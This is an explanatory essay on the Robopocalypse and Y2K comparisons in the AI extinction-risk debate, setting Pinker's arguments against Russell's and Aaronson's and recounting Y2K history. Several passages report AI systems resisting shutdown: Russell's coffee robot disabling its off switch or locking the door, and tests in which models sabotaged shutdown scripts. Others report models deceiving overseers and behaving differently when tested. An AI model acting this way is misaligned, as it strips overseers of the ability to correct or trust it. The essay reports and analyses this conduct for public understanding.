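# The Robopocalypse and Y2K comparisons in the debate over AI extinction risk, and how expert and public views differ

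## What the Robopocalypse and Y2K comparisons say

The Robopocalypse and Y2K comparisons are two common replies to the warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. "Robopocalypse" is a mocking name for the scenario in which machines subjugate or destroy humanity, and a critic who uses it is likening the warning to killer-robot films. The Y2K bug was a fault in software that stored years as two digits, which programmers expected to cause failures at the start of 2000. Planes did not fall out of the sky that night, so a critic who calls AI "the new Y2K" usually means that this scare will pass too. Both labels are vague about AI, and people who use the same one often make different claims.

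### The warning itself

People who warn of extinction have two kinds of event in mind. In one, developers build AI that is more capable than people, discover that its aims differ from what they intended, and find that they can no longer correct it. In the other, the AI works as designed, but its users turn it to mass killing, for instance by having it help them make a biological weapon. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios news explainer from September 2026, makes the same distinction.

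The first kind of event usually involves superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Most people who fear superintelligence do not expect it to hate anyone. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, by Newport, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky compares humans to ants whose heap is replaced by a skyscraper: "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper."

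Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. The international panel of experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, considers loss of control more likely if systems are misaligned. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Expert opinion on how likely this is overall "varies greatly", according to the panel.

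Existential risk covers both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a world where people live on but never again have a say in what happens to them. Most surveys of AI researchers therefore ask about extinction together with a permanent and severe loss of human control. The best-known public statement of the worry refers only to extinction. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a single sentence, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reproduces. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to rank that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

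P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often give one without a definition or a date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, notes that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe in general, extinction, or permanent disempowerment. This makes the estimates that Axios collected hard to compare. Elon Musk has said around 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, but for "a catastrophic outcome", which might be a different event. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust and regards any figure as a wild guess. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is listed at 99.99% by Axios and at 99.9% in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which implies a tenfold difference in the chance of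 survival. Hinton told CNN that anyone who produces such estimates is "really just making a wild guess". Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, as would reading much into the gap between any two of them.

### Where the two labels come from

The word "Robopocalypse" owes much of its popularity to a novel of that name, published in June 2011 by Daniel H. Wilson, who trained in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. In the book, a scientist creates an AI called Archos, which declares humanity obsolete and kills him by removing the oxygen from the laboratory. Months later, at "Zero Hour", driverless cars hunt pedestrians and lifts drop their passengers. The survivors regroup, find allies among freed robots, and win. The novel was a bestseller, and in November 2026 Ron Howard and Akiva Goldsman acquired the rights for a television series. The images associated with the word come mostly from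 the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984 and show a military computer network trying to exterminate humanity.

These stories have an enemy with a grudge or a mission, and a war that people can fight. Yudkowsky's ants, killed when people build a skyscraper, have neither. The label therefore fits some versions of the warning better than others, and a critic who has rebutted the idea of a hostile AI like Archos has not yet addressed the danger of an AI that kills people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

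Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, did more than anyone to bring both labels into the debate over AI. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* argues that human life has been improving on most measures and that prophets of doom have a poor record. That spring he adapted an essay from the book for Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*. It describes a danger that AI will subjugate humanity, "intentionally or accidentally", and says people sometimes call this the Robopocalypse and illustrate it with stills from the *Terminator* films. Pinker did not coin the term. Besides evil robots, the essay disputes the scenario in which a machine ruins the world by following a badly chosen instruction literally, which he treats as a newer plot in the same genre.

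Pinker had made the Y2K comparison earlier, in answer to a question about thinking machines that the website Edge put to scientists and writers. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) judged the fear of computers running amok "closer to the Y2K bug than the Manhattan Project". Three years later, in an essay for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* that also came out of the book, he listed annihilation by AI among the threats that "strike me as the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug". He added that the Y2K panic does not mean every warning of catastrophe is a false alarm, a qualification that people who borrow the line tend to leave out. The trade press picked up the comparison. *Harvard psychologist*, an item in Becker's Hospital Review, carried a headline calling AI fear-mongering "the Y2K of the 21st century", though its text included the qualification.

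The label was still in use in November 2026, when Smith (2026) put it in the headline *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. Other writers have drawn different lessons from Y2K. In late 2023 the columnist Peggy Noonan wrote in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real* that computers did not cause the havoc the world braced for before 2000, but later did cause havoc in social and political life, while few people were watching. She wants people to treat AI as they treated Y2K, "only real". The historian Zachary Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, holds that Y2K cannot show whether AI will end the world, but that it can help people notice how far banks, telephone networks and power supplies come to depend on systems that most people never see.

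### Four claims behind the labels

A critic who says "Robopocalypse" or "Y2K" may be claiming that the danger is unreal, that it is real but exaggerated by media and fiction, that informed people do not fear it, or that ordinary engineering will deal with it. In the Popular Science essay, Pinker argues that the danger is unreal, that most experts are not worried, and that engineers will handle AI as they handle any other technology. He does not argue that a real danger has been exaggerated, because he never grants that it is real. These claims are easy to confuse because they all support worrying less, but they rest on different kinds of evidence, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

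Showing that the danger is unreal requires finding the step in the story that fails. Pinker tries to do this when he calls scenarios about badly instructed machines "self-refuting" because, he argues, nobody clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would put it in charge of everything without testing it. His argument may be wrong, but it is the right kind of reason. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, instead dismisses the extinction story as "nonsense with no basis in fact" and cites earlier panics, such as a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine. Failed predictions are a reason to be less trusting of people who predict disaster, but they don't show where the reasoning about AI goes wrong, because the mistaken famine predictions rested on reasoning about food.

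Other critics grant that there is a danger but dispute its size. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* in response to the television appearances of Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic that month (TechSpot, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, 2026). Marcus writes that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and blames the AI industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else.

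These are claims about where a belief came from and how it spread, so the evidence for them is historical, such as who said what first, what specialists were saying while the headlines ran, and who gained from the story. Such evidence can explain why people are frightened, but it is weaker evidence of how frightened they should be, because real dangers get exaggerated coverage too. A danger's appearance in film plots also does little to show whether it is real. A picture caption in the *Globe and Mail* essay lists nuclear war and climate change among the subjects of apocalyptic fiction, along with zombies and dragons, and Pinker regards the first two as serious and unsolved.

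The claim about informed people is the easiest to check, because researchers can ask them. Pinker wrote in 2018 that most experts in artificial intelligence, and most experts in human intelligence, were not losing sleep over the matter, but he gave no figures for either group. The largest relevant survey came five years later, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One result partly supports him, since nearly 55% of the 671 respondents who were asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". That question measures what researchers think of other people's fears, not how large they think the risk is. Even a clear answer about the size of the risk would show only what experts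 believe, and Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI who have, as far as anyone knows, no unusual skill at forecasting.

In 2015 Pinker compared the safeguards that AI would need with those on food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars, and thought common sense would supply them. In the 2018 essay he describes AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. Judging this view requires technical evidence about whether tests catch dangerous faults before release, whether safeguards hold when a system becomes more capable, and whether there is time to learn from failures. Pinker's confidence in 2015 relied heavily on the last point. He thought progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow" and expected plenty of time for feedback, with people "wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

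According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become better at planning and at undermining oversight since January 2025, which makes it harder to evaluate what they can do. This is a problem for an argument that depends on testing. But Axios reports that the panel behind the report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The household comparison also has a weakness: a manufacturer can learn from a bad table saw and release a better one because most customers survive, whereas extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake.

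The difference between these claims matters most with Y2K, because critics can tell the story of the bug in two ways. Pinker describes a false alarm in which little would have broken and programmers took credit for preventing a disaster that was never coming. Loeb calls it "a challenge that was successfully met", a real fault that a great many people found and repaired in time. Critics who think the AI danger is unreal need Pinker's version, while those who trust the engineers need Loeb's and must also accept that the repairs happened because people took the warnings seriously and spent money on them. A critic can't comfortably use both versions at once, and someone who says only "the new Y2K" could mean either.

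### Five per cent and 73 per cent

Surveys are a source of confusion in this debate. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

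The 5% is a probability and the 73% is a share of people, so a researcher who answered "5%" could consistently have told the pollster that she was very concerned. Someone who believes in a Y2K-style scare can read the two figures as a calm profession and a panicking public, as they would predict, while someone who takes the warning seriously can read them as experts giving humanity a one-in-twenty chance of ruin and a public that has sensibly noticed.

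## The argument that robot takeover is a projection of human fears

Steven Pinker has made the fullest case that the danger of an AI takeover is unreal. Part of his argument is that people imagine a clever machine and give it their own vices. In Big Think's summary, the dread of evil machines "really says more about our own psyches than it does about robots". In essays and debates between 2015 and 2023, Pinker also argued that the takeover story fails even on its own assumptions.

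### Being clever and wanting power

Pinker argues, crediting the philosopher David Hume, that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and does not supply the goal itself. Humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection, which is a competition, produced both. A machine designed by engineers has no such history, and Pinker writes in Popular Science that it could just as easily think like the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, which cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. In a 2015 passage reprinted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he says that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". An essay in Skeptic that builds on his case quotes his suggestion that AI might instead develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

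This is a good answer to Archos, the hostile AI of the novel *Robopocalypse*, but the researchers who worry most about AI accept the same distinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis: an agent with more or less any level of intelligence can have more or less any final goal. Pinker dismissed the term as a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's point in a debate recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020).

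In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, an idea Bostrom later developed as "instrumental convergence". Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more money, energy and computing power. On this view, a machine could resist people even if it had no urge to rule them.

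Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives an everyday example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Someone tells a robot to fetch the coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that.

Suppose a robot fetching coffee scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. There is a 10% chance that someone will press its off switch on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch first, the only risk is a 1% chance of failing to deliver, so its expected score is 0.99. It therefore disables the switch, even though the score doesn't reward survival and the robot has no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee.

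An obvious fix is to deduct 0.2 for tampering with the switch. Disabling it then yields only 0.79, so the robot leaves it alone. But locking the kitchen door, which the designer forgot to penalise, would keep people away from the switch just as well. If locking the door adds only a 2% chance of failure, its expected value is 0.98, so the robot locks it. The designer can penalise that too, but must then anticipate the robot's next workaround.

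Russell would rather make the robot unsure of its goal. Suppose it believes there is a 90% chance that the coffee is worth 1 to its owner and a 10% chance that it is worth −5, perhaps because her doctor has forbidden caffeine. Disabling the off switch and carrying on is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. Leaving the switch working is worth 0.9 if she presses it only when the coffee would hurt her, because a press then replaces a loss of 5 with 0. The robot therefore has a reason to let her switch it off, but that reason depends on her judgement. If she pressed the switch by mistake in more than about 56% of the cases where coffee was fine, the robot would do better to disable it. A robot that became certain of her wishes would also have nothing to learn from the switch. Russell admits that the approach has another weakness, because people's preferences change and such a machine might change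 them to suit itself.

In the debate, Pinker called the survival argument fallacious. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony. These examples refute the claim that every complex or intelligent system must preserve itself at all costs, but they are less effective against the case of the coffee robot. An iPhone doesn't choose actions by predicting their results. The bee gives up its life because that serves its goal, and the robot would do the same if destroying itself were the best way to deliver the coffee.

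Pinker returned to the subject in 2023, when the political commentator Hanania published their email exchange in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. He wrote that only a "hypothetical clueless engineer" would think it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximising its power. He may be right, but in Russell's example nobody gave the robot that goal.

The *Skeptic* essay makes another argument, borrowed from the science writer Michael Chorost, that a machine without feelings can't want anything. Pinker's own account of purpose contradicts this. His essay on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, explains purpose as control guided by the gap between the present state and a goal state, so even a thermostat, which has no feelings, has a purpose in this sense.

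His contrast between designed and evolved minds also fits current AI less well than it fitted the systems of 2015. Developers train a language model rather than writing its aims into it line by line. They train it on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who scheme and cling to life, and then reward it for the behaviour they like. The model could therefore pick up human motives without natural selection.

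Published tests suggest that the coffee problem can arise in practice, at least on a small scale. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that some models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down while they were working through a set of maths problems. Other evaluators have seen models deceive their overseers when an assigned goal conflicted with what their makers wanted. The scenarios were contrived, and in some models resistance to shutdown became much rarer once the instructions stated plainly that shutdown came first. That points more to confusion over priorities than to a drive to survive. Russell describes this kind of confusion, and it counts against the idea that such behaviour requires the psychology of an alpha male.

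### What thinking alone can achieve

Pinker also rejects the idea of intelligence as a "wish-granting potion" that animals have a little of, people have more of, and a future machine will have in unlimited supply. He thinks intelligence is a collection of gadgets, each suited to its own kind of problem. He writes that fearing a smarter machine will conquer us makes about as much sense as fearing that jets, which fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what a human mind can, is a "barely coherent" idea.

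The computer scientist Scott Aaronson addressed this in his 2018 *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, which praises the book warmly and says that other dangers worry him more than AI does. But he finds it obvious that general problem-solving ability exists, that Isaac Newton had more of it than a dullard, and that the dullard has more than a chicken. He also doubts that Newton was near the physical limit, since human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food our ancestors could find. Russell's answer is that nobody needs a single scale of intelligence. He told Pinker that chimpanzees beat people at remembering strings of digits but get little benefit from it.

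Events have weakened this part of the case. In 2018 Pinker called each AI system an "idiot savant" and wrote that he knew of no projects to build AGI. In reply, *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019) cites a count of at least 45. By 2022 Pinker conceded that language models had refuted his intuitions about what a large trained network could do. But he still objected that being astonished by a machine is no substitute for saying what general intelligence consists of.

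Pinker's point about knowledge has held up better. People learn how the world works by proposing explanations and testing them, and the tests can't be rushed. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that instantly designs a faster chip for itself but still needs factories, energy and materials from all over the world to make it. Without human help, Pinker says, such a machine would be an "impotent brain in a vat".

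In his review, Aaronson responds by imagining a mammoth that sees the first humans and reasons that these hairless apes are clever but it is bigger, and that cleverness can't turn itself into spears. The mammoth would have been right for a long time. Aaronson estimates that humans took between ten thousand and a million years to overwhelm the other large animals, so the example supports Pinker on speed but counts against him on the eventual result. People are also less reluctant to help than the vat example suggests. They already connect AI systems to computers, money and laboratories because it is useful.

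Aaronson and Pinker argued about speed in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Aaronson's test case was a simulation of Albert Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, he argued, it would find special relativity within hours. If equally fast copies of other geniuses were added, Aaronson thinks almost anyone would call the result superintelligent, whether or not anyone can define the word.

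Pinker replied that a thousandfold speed-up does little for a search that grows exponentially. If the number of possible theories doubles with each added unit of complexity, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units, because ten doublings multiply the number of theories by 1,024. Aaronson objected that Pinker had switched the hypothetical, which was a sped-up machine that already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts.

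Pinker's second reply is harder to rebut. Experiments take time however fast scientists think, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." If a ten-year project is half thinking and half waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the first half from five years to about two days. The waiting still takes five years, so the project finishes only about twice as fast.

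Mathematics lets researchers study the thinking half alone, because a proof needs no laboratory. In 2022 Aaronson listed original proofs among the things that would show, by the end of the decade, how far language models could go. Two were announced in November 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Aaronson also announced that month, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that an AI system had settled a conjecture that bears his name. These results considerably weaken the claims that machines can only extrapolate from examples and that reasoning without experiment would not get them far.

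The argument has lost ground mostly in mathematics, though. A computer can check a proof line by line, but not a foreign policy or a plan to seize power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and the pace of human and organisational change to determine the effects. This is close to Pinker's point about the stubbornness of the world, but they don't make his claim that general intelligence makes no sense.

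The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once imagined a machine that, told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, would take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Claude helped to settle the hypothesis without taking over any resources. This is mildly reassuring about present systems, but it is little evidence of how a machine would behave if it could take those resources and had no other way to finish the task.

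### A genius that misunderstands its orders

In the best-known scenario of accidental catastrophe, someone tells a powerful AI to make paperclips, and it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Pinker considers this self-refuting because a machine intelligent enough to rearrange matter could not misunderstand the request, since working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. He says a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the light only in a comedy like *Get Smart*.

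He has largely been proved right about understanding. Today's language models cope well with vague and badly worded requests, and the worry about a literal-minded genie now looks dated. But a system can know what people meant and still not act on it. A tax adviser may understand what a legislature intended by a rule and use a loophole anyway, because clients pay for lower tax bills.

Aaronson pointed out that this argument conflicts with Pinker's argument about motives. Pinker says a clever machine needn't crave power because goals are separate from intelligence, but if they are separate, the machine needn't care what its makers intended either. Russell made much the same objection in 2020, saying that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish". A defender could answer that engineers will train machines to act on their understanding of their makers' intentions, as developers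 of language models already try to do. That is a reasonable hope, but it is a prediction about engineering, and a defender who relies on it gives up the claim that the scenario contradicts itself.

Pinker also objects that no sane designer gives a machine a single goal. A car has to get from A to B, but it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell considers the number of goals irrelevant, since any list of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether the ranking leaves out anything that people care about. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, he says, yet plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser tends to push whatever the list omits to an extreme, because this achieves a little more of what the list contains.

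Russell recalled a Facebook exchange with Yann LeCun, who had said that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. Russell offered the example of optimising for clicks. By Russell's account, LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when asked why, said it was the wrong objective. In this story, competent engineers chose the wrong goal for a system that reached billions of people, but they also noticed and changed it, which is how Pinker expects things to go.

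### Testing before handing over control

Pinker's other reason for calling the paperclip story self-refuting is that he trusts engineers to test such a machine first. In the essay on Wiener he extends this trust to whole societies, whose laws, norms and institutions he thinks prophets of technological doom ignore. He points out that if technology drove repression, speech in the West should have become less free as communications improved, yet Enlightenment thinkers were guillotined when people still wrote with quills.

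Russell has less faith in testing. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of sums and still sold it with an arithmetic fault. Testing an AI that acts in the world is far harder, because a full test would have to cover every way it could use the world to reach its objective.

The history of safety devices also supports Pinker's argument less than he supposes. In the emails to Hanania, he mentioned the ground-fault circuit interrupter, which prevents electrocutions by cutting the power when current leaks. American wiring rules began to require it only in the 1970s, some ninety years after the first homes had electric light. Aviation became safe in the same way, through the investigation of one crash after another. As with table saws, engineers learned from accidents that most people survived. Aaronson adds that humans have knowingly built things capable of mass destruction, including nuclear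 weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. He also notes that dangerous software would be much easier to copy than a bomb.

Evidence from current systems supports each side on a different question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so passing a test gives less assurance. The panel's view that systems at the time could not cause a loss of control supports Pinker, but it dates from early 2026, before the models that proved the theorems, and it can't settle what more capable models would do.

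Pinker has an ingenious reply on testing. He argues that people can't foresee everything a superintelligent machine might do because the world is too chaotic and human reactions too unpredictable, but that the machine's own plans would go wrong for the same reasons. This is a strong objection to stories in which an AI foresees every countermove, but a machine could do great harm without perfect foresight.

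Pinker also objects to the argument that extinction would be so bad that even a minute chance of it deserves attention. If ten quadrillion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion risk amounts to an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Pinker told Russell that by that logic we should take precautions against "toxic killer gerbils". Russell answered that asking questions would be sensible if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. Pinker's objection is sound against anyone who relies on minute probabilities, but most people who fear AI don't think the probability is minute.

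His reasons appear in the 2023 emails, where he complains that AI theorists pile one doubtful assumption on another until they are far from anything experience supports. Five steps that are each 70% likely, given the ones before, have only a 17% chance of all being true. Multiplying the probabilities is useful, and easy to forget when a story is vivid. But it applies only where every step is necessary, and a 17% risk would still be alarming.

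### The quarrel over quotations

Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, criticised Pinker's scholarship as well as his reasoning. Pinker had quoted the political economist Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey told Torres that the words were accurate but "taken completely out of context", since he did believe that an ecological disaster was possible. Pinker had also used the writer Kai Bird's line that humanity is "screwed" to introduce fatalism about risks in general, but Bird was writing about nuclear war and hadn't meant that it was inevitable. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, a longer version of Torres's critique, examines the text almost sentence by sentence. The mathematician Haggstrom (2019) found it persuasive and wrote that he no longer considered Pinker an honest scholar. He also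 disclosed that he helped to run a research programme on which Torres had been a guest.

Pinker answered in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He said he had used the quotations as apt phrases and had never claimed that the people he quoted agreed with him. Zencey had acknowledged to him that apocalyptic thinking is seductive, but added "that doesn't make it wrong". Pinker's defence is fair as far as the book's wording goes, but a reader could easily have thought Zencey agreed with him. Neither quotation is about AI, so they don't affect the strength of Pinker's arguments about machines.

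The complaint about Russell matters more. Pinker had listed him among the AI experts who publicly doubt that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe, and Russell told Torres that this was incorrect. Pinker defended the listing, replying that the article he had cited also gave five reasons for optimism, and that Russell habitually imagined a machine without obvious safeguards and then announced that it needed them.

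Russell's position was more qualified than either of them made it sound. He told Pinker in 2020 that, if he had to bet, he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings and, if people couldn't solve the problem, severe restrictions on further development. But he said people would impose those restrictions only if somebody had been talking about how the machines could fail.

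## What happened with the Y2K bug and what it shows about AI warnings

Stuart Russell argued that people restrain a dangerous technology only if somebody has been talking about how it could fail. Many people talked about how Y2K could cause failures, and governments and companies then spent perhaps $200 billion on repairs. Very little broke on 1 January 2000. Pinker regards the warnings as a false alarm about a danger that was absent or slight, while the officials who ran the repairs say they averted a disaster. A quiet night would be expected under either explanation, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

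### A subtraction that goes wrong

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of each year. They expected the problem to disappear as owners updated their machines and software, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999).

Suppose a bank pays 5% simple interest on $1,000 deposited on 1 January 1999. A year later, its program subtracts the deposit year from the current year to count the years of interest. With four-digit years, it gets 2000 − 1999 = 1 and adds $50. With two-digit years, it gets 00 − 99 = −99, so it multiplies $50 by −99 and takes $4,950 out of the account. A pension program with the same flaw would calculate the age of a woman born in 1930 as 00 − 30 = −30 instead of 70, and reject her as too young.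 *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* mentions a real case in which a New York man was charged a $91,000 late fee on a rented video, which is about the fee for a century at $2.50 a day.

The obvious repair was to widen every year to four digits. Programmers often preferred "windowing", which keeps the two digits and adds a rule, for instance that 00 to 40 means 2000 to 2040 and anything higher means the 1900s. Under that rule, a man born in 1935 seems to have been born in 2035, so windowing can fail on records that contain birth dates, as the Wall Street economist Yardeni (1998) pointed out in *Year 2000 Recession?*. Each repair was simple, but it was hard to find every place that needed one in billions of lines of code that few programmers had documented, and then to test whether the repaired programs still worked with one another.

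### Warnings and forecasts

Specialists knew about the Y2K bug long before the public did. Anderson (1999) writes in *The Millennium Bug* that computer science students at Cambridge University, where he taught computer security, had heard about it since the mid-1970s. In 1986, he was working for a bank that was installing new accounting software when his boss noticed that it used two-digit years. It would begin to fail in 1999, starting with 180-day deposits maturing after the end of the century. The response was "vitriolic" because the board had already approved the system. His boss resigned the next February, and the bank later spent a fortune on the problem.

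The US government began coordinated Y2K repairs in 1995, and President Clinton created a council on the problem in February 1998. A month later, GAO, the government's auditor, warned in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) that at their current pace agencies would not fix all their mission-critical systems in time. That December, delegates from about 120 countries met at the United Nations. John Koskinen, who chaired Clinton's council, thought perhaps half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates when the group met again in June 1999.

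Nobody knows exactly what the work cost. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview published by the State Department's Office of International Information Programs, Koskinen guessed that this was close to half of the world's total, which is the source of the $200 billion figure. Other estimates reached $500 billion. Koskinen's figure is easier to defend because the American half is based on reports of actual spending. Some of the money went on new computers that companies would have bought within two or three years anyway.

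The most alarming predictions were labelled TEOTWAWKI, for "the end of the world as we know it". Koskinen recalled that many of the people making them were programmers who had seen large software projects fail and doubted that anyone could finish this one. Yardeni was more moderate. He put the chance of a severe global recession at 30% in July 1997, 40% that November and 60% in March 1998, with American output falling by at least 4%. He admitted that there was "nothing scientific" about the figure, which he gave to convey how concerned he was. Many p(doom) estimates also express a level of concern rather than the result of a scientific calculation. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a devastating worldwide recession.

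At a Cambridge seminar in July 1998, Anderson gave a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours, and a 15% chance of lesser but still significant trouble. He gave a 60% chance of disruption reaching Britain through business failures overseas, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. He had also bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly because of the bug. The fact that little went wrong in January 2000 hardly refutes a forecast like his. The median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues also answered 5%, and a good outcome from AI would not show that answer to be wrong either.

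Official forecasts became milder as repairs progressed. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a Senate committee report from early 1999, predicted no major or lasting breakdown of essential services in the United States, though the senators worried about other countries, according to Internet Scout's summary. Late that year, Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", CBS News reported in *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. People who cite Y2K as a failed prophecy of collapse are therefore thinking of the early or extreme forecasts. Outsiders remained more pessimistic than officials. In November 1999, a British business group was still advising travellers to avoid Germany and Italy for five weeks around the New Year.

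### The failures of January 2000

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, counted hundreds of computer problems since 1 January and found that none had caused serious disruption. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down after reading the date as 1900. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. An American military satellite system failed at its ground station, and a court in the Italian city of Bari lost its 1999 data. More serious problems included dialysis machine failures in Egypt, a boiler pump problem that left 8,900 people in the far east of Russia without heat, and a system failure at a Ukrainian nuclear plant that cut its output by 45%.

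The committee took the list from news services and other sources it considered reliable, but it could not confirm each incident or be sure that Y2K was the cause. A few entries look doubtful, such as a breakdown of emergency phone lines in Minneapolis on 30 January, during a system upgrade.

Many other failures probably went unreported. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the official international monitoring website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Bennett told the Senate that people abroad "were simply embarrassed", as the Deseret News reported in *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The list also cites surveys in which about 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures. So the bug did cause failures, but people coped with them.

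### Why so little broke

Koskinen had no doubt that the repairs were the reason. If everyone had stopped work two years earlier, he said, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, payroll systems would have failed, and telephone and some power systems would have deteriorated over time. Los Angeles County had checked thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% of those with computer controls would have stopped. The Senate committee also judged the spending necessary. These people were informed, but they were assessing work they had led or urged on others, and none could observe what would have happened without it.

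The economist John Quiggin had doubted the scare in the Australian press since 1998. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argues that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems and that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, yet neither suffered noticeably more than the countries that spent heavily. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson* acknowledges that sceptics make the same point about South Korea and Russia. Many of America's 23 million small businesses were also unprepared, and few of them reported trouble.

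Quiggin also thinks people could have predicted this. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, partly because many organisations' financial year 2000 began then. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This is a clever use of early evidence, but many of the systems that got through 1999 safely had already been repaired.

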